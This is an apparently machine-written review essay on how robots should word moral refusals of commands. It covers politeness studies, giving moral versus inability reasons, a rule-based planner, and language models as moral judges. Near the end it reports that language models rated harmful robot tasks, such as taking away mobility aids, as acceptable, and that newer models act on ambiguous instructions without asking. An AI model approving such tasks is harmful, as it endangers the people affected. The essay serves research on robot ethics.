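Researchers usually discuss the tone of a refusal in terms of face, a concept from politeness theory. Face is the public self-image that people try to protect. It includes the wish to be approved of and the wish to be free to act. A remark's face threat is the degree to which it endangers either wish. A moral refusal endangers both, because it denies the person who made the request what they wanted and implies that they shouldn't have wanted it.

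A robot that rebukes someone too sharply may seem rude, but one that is too gentle about something serious may seem to approve of the request, which is the impression the new module was meant to prevent. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) therefore proposed in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a refusal's face threat should be proportional to the gravity of the request.

They tested this with videos of Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships from the other. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replies with a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). All 58 participants watched all four combinations of request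 and reply and rated Pepper's harshness on a scale where 50 was ideal. The table gives the verdict on each combination, with its Bayes factor.

| Request | Gentle question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (88,850) |
| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The results follow the pattern Jackson, Wen and Williams predicted, but only one of the four is strong. Pepper clearly became less likeable only when it answered a minor request with a rebuke (Bayes factor 96). The other three Bayes factors are low enough to count only as weak evidence. The researchers conclude that a robot should respond gently when in doubt, at least if its designers want people to like it.

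Whether Pepper replied gently or with a rebuke made no meaningful difference to how permissible people thought it would be for the robot to comply. This is probably because the gentle reply, though also a question, questioned the request itself, whereas "which wallet?" would have taken the request for granted. However, nobody rated permissibility before hearing a reply, so the two replies may have shifted people's views equally.

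### Polite but direct

People seem to accept only some of the ways a robot can soften a refusal. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2025), Mott, Smith and colleagues recruited 200 people online to repeat an earlier laboratory study of 31 students at an engineering university. In their videos, a robot helps two people, Sam and Riley, build circuits. When Sam leaves the room, Riley makes one of four requests, ranging from tampering with the code Sam needs to collect payment to a harmless prank.

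The robot refused in one of four styles. It was blunt, or it apologized formally and appealed to the rules, or it spoke informally like a friend, or it only hinted at its disapproval. Each participant saw four pairings of request and style, with each request and each style appearing once.

People rated the formal style the most appropriate, at 6.1 out of 7, followed by the blunt style at 5.8, the chummy at 5.2 and the hinting at 5.1. The formal and blunt refusals also seemed about equally likely to be effective, while hinting came last by a wide margin. One participant complained about the vague replies, "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" This resembles the original problem with clarification requests.

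Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that the robot should adjust its harshness to the gravity of the request, but only by using direct language. Their data support the restriction to direct language much better than the adjustment in harshness. If matching harshness to gravity mattered, the most effective style should have changed with the request, but the Bayes factor was about 8 to 1 against this. Mott and colleagues suggest that their four requests may have covered too narrow a range of wrongdoing. That is possible, since even the prank was played on someone who had left the room.

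The gentle question in the Battleship study was indirect, so the two studies' findings conflict slightly. The formal style could reconcile them, because people found it the politest of the four and still understood it as a refusal. The module's sentences are already direct and cite a rule, so an apology and better grammar would bring them fairly close to the style people preferred.

A robot can also offer an alternative when it refuses. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate replies to risky orders, such as carrying a crate heavier than the robot's limit. People most trusted refusals that proposed an alternative, such as fetching a trolley. The module already does something similar when it turns down the fragile vase and fetches the plastic one.

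### Why "I'm not able to" is a risky reason

The module gives the same kind of explanation whether an interpretation is forbidden or impossible. This causes trouble only for orders that are both forbidden and impossible.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who has forgotten her computer and asks Pepper to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his password. Pepper could truthfully answer that its arm motors are too weak to carry it. But listeners expect a speaker to give the reason that matters, so Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped her. Like the old clarification request, the answer suggests a willingness that the robot doesn't have.

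Giving only the moral reason can also mislead, because Alice may think Pepper can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons takes longer, and the remark about motors may make the moral objection sound less serious. To find out which answer people prefer, Hanson and colleagues filmed a Nao robot standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other person tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper, and the cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The nine resulting orders vary separately in how wrong they are and how hard they would be for the robot.

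Each of 97 participants saw three of the orders, each with four possible refusals, and picked the best refusal each time. They made 291 choices:

| Reason given in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason alone | 132 | 45% |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Inability alone | 13 | 4% |

Almost nine choices in ten included the moral reason, and people chose refusals that cited only inability even less often than refusals that gave no reason. Their preferences hardly changed with how wrong or difficult the order was. That may be partly because they thought all the orders were wrong, even the ones with an empty cup.

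People who wanted both reasons often said that users should know what a robot can do, or that hearing about its limits would discourage them from asking again. Others thought that mentioning inability weakened the moral reason. One wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Mentioning inability is probably more valuable than the experiment suggests, because the researchers had already told participants what the robot would find difficult.

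The module should therefore give a moral reason priority over a practical one whenever both apply. Suppose someone says "Punch the student" when Bob is close by and Alice is across the room. The rules forbid punching either of them, and the robot also can't reach Alice. If the module records only the distance in her case, the robot will say that it can't punch Alice because she is too far away. A listener could reasonably infer that the robot would punch her if she were closer.

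Actions the robot doesn't know how to perform may be an even bigger problem. If the trial run finds no plan, there may be no steps to check against the rules. The robot would then say it doesn't know how to do something it should have refused on principle. Programmers could avoid this by having the robot check the requested act itself against the rules, even when it can't perform it.

### When a short refusal is too broad

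In the cash-box experiment, Pepper gave the same reason twice, once for each box. Jackson suggests that "I cannot steal because it is forbidden" might be better. This shorter sentence is easier to follow, and it makes clear that the rule covers stealing in general. Someone who hears only that Pepper can't steal the green box or the red one might still wonder whether it could steal a blue one.

The same shortcut fails when a rule depends on the object or the place. A robot may hit a baseball but not a person, so "I cannot hit" would be false. It may speak loudly outdoors but not in a library, so "I cannot speak loudly" would be misleading. A good refusal has to mention the person or the library, but should leave out details that make no difference, such as the colour of the cash box.

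To find out which details matter, the robot needs rules that include their own conditions. The goal manager originally had only a list of forbidden actions and states, which applied wherever the robot was. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues connected DIARC to a planner that can handle rules tied to a context. Each rule has a context C and an action or state x. If x is forbidden in C, the planner adds this constraint:

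for every step k of the plan: not (C is true at k and x is true at k)

If a rule makes x obligatory in C, the constraint excludes any step at which C is true and x is false. The planner combines these constraints with the robot's goal and the preconditions of its actions. A solver, a program that tries to satisfy many logical conditions at once, then searches for a plan that meets them all.

The robot also has to identify where it is. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Another program divides the cloud into small blocks and compares their features with those of places it has learned, giving more weight to the most informative blocks. It then sends the goal manager a label such as "corridor" or "washroom", which the planner uses as a fact about the robot's situation.

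Jackson and colleagues tested the system with an order to report who was in a room. The robot would have to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture, and then report the occupants. One rule forbade taking pictures in the washroom. The planner returned the three steps in order for a corridor, a laboratory and a study room, but found no plan for the washroom. The researchers used laser data recorded earlier, and the robot didn't carry out any of the plans.

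When no plan exists, the planner returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, rules and preconditions that can't all hold together. Here it showed that taking a picture conflicted with being in the washroom. With this information, the robot could give a short and accurate refusal, saying that it can't report who is in the washroom because it would have to take a picture, and pictures are not allowed there. The order was harmless and only a step in the middle broke a rule, so "I cannot report occupants" would have been baffling and too broad. In the thesis, Jackson left turning the core into a spoken sentence for future work.

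A minimal core contains enough to explain why a plan fails, but it may omit some of the reasons. This drawback matters in light of the later experiment by Hanson and colleagues. If the robot's camera were broken, that alone would rule out the plan, and the core might not mention the privacy rule. The robot would then give inability as its only reason. A designer could guard against this by running the planner again as if the camera worked, to see whether a moral rule would still block the plan.

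### Language models as moral judges

DIARC can refuse an order on moral grounds only if someone has given it a rule that applies. A language model might recognise an immoral order without such a rule, and it can also phrase the refusal. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading example, Briggs and colleagues warned against using language models to phrase refusals. They argued that people are sensitive to the exact wording of a refusal, and that these models produced text without regard to whether it was accurate or moral.

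The first results with a stronger model were mixed. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 eight scenarios, such as a student asking a robot teacher for an exam answer. GPT-4 ranked five possible replies, including obeying. It put obeying last in seven scenarios and fourth in the other.

GPT-4's explanations matched people's preferences less well. The researchers showed each of 100 people one scenario and asked whether the robot should mainly cite its role ("a good teacher will not give their students answers"), the situation or both. Sixty-four people chose differently from GPT-4's top reply, yet 80 rated that reply as appropriate. People's ratings depended heavily on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse, and apparently not on whether they agreed with its reason. Nineteen people thought the robot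 should have obeyed, so a robot that refuses will sometimes face a user who sees nothing wrong with the order.

That version of GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its task was easy. The replies were already written, and none was a clarification request, so GPT-4 could not have made the mistake Jackson and Williams identified.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues set a harder test in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They asked several language models to rate 31 harmful robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and to say how feasible each one was. The prompt described the tasks as objects to move or facts to pass on, without naming the type of wrongdoing. All the models failed, and the tasks they accepted included taking away people's mobility aids. But a model failed if it approved even one harmful task,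 so we can't infer much from that result alone about how often a model would go wrong. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5.

Newer models have a different weakness when an order is ambiguous. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. The models saw photographs of real scenes and planned responses to instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. When an instruction could refer to several objects, such as "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, the models asked for clarification or otherwise held back only 2.6% of the time. They usually picked an object and planned the action. When the object was missing, they held back 41.3% of the time.

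These models seldom ask anything, so they would seldom ask the misleading question. Designers can change this quite easily. When Yeke and colleagues added instructions and examples that encouraged holding back, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 held back in 93.6% of a sample of 1,000 tasks of all types, up from 18.2%. But they tested only harmless commands and explicitly left harmful ones to other benchmarks.

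Kuzmenko and Shvai let simulated robots choose among obeying, refusing in several styles, asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. Asking halves the robot's uncertainty about how dangerous an order is, but doesn't help it work out which object the person means. The simulation also assumes that asking has no direct effect on the person's trust or mood, so it leaves out the possibility that a question about a harmful order could itself do damage.

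| Test | Harmful orders | Unclear which object is meant | Robot can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Azeem and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yeke and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kuzmenko and Shvai | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the four tests includes an order that is both ambiguous and immoral. A model could do well on all of them and still respond to "Punch the student" by asking which student. The improvement Yeke and colleagues achieved might make this more likely, since a model that has learned to ask whenever an order is unclear may ask before considering whether the order is wrong.
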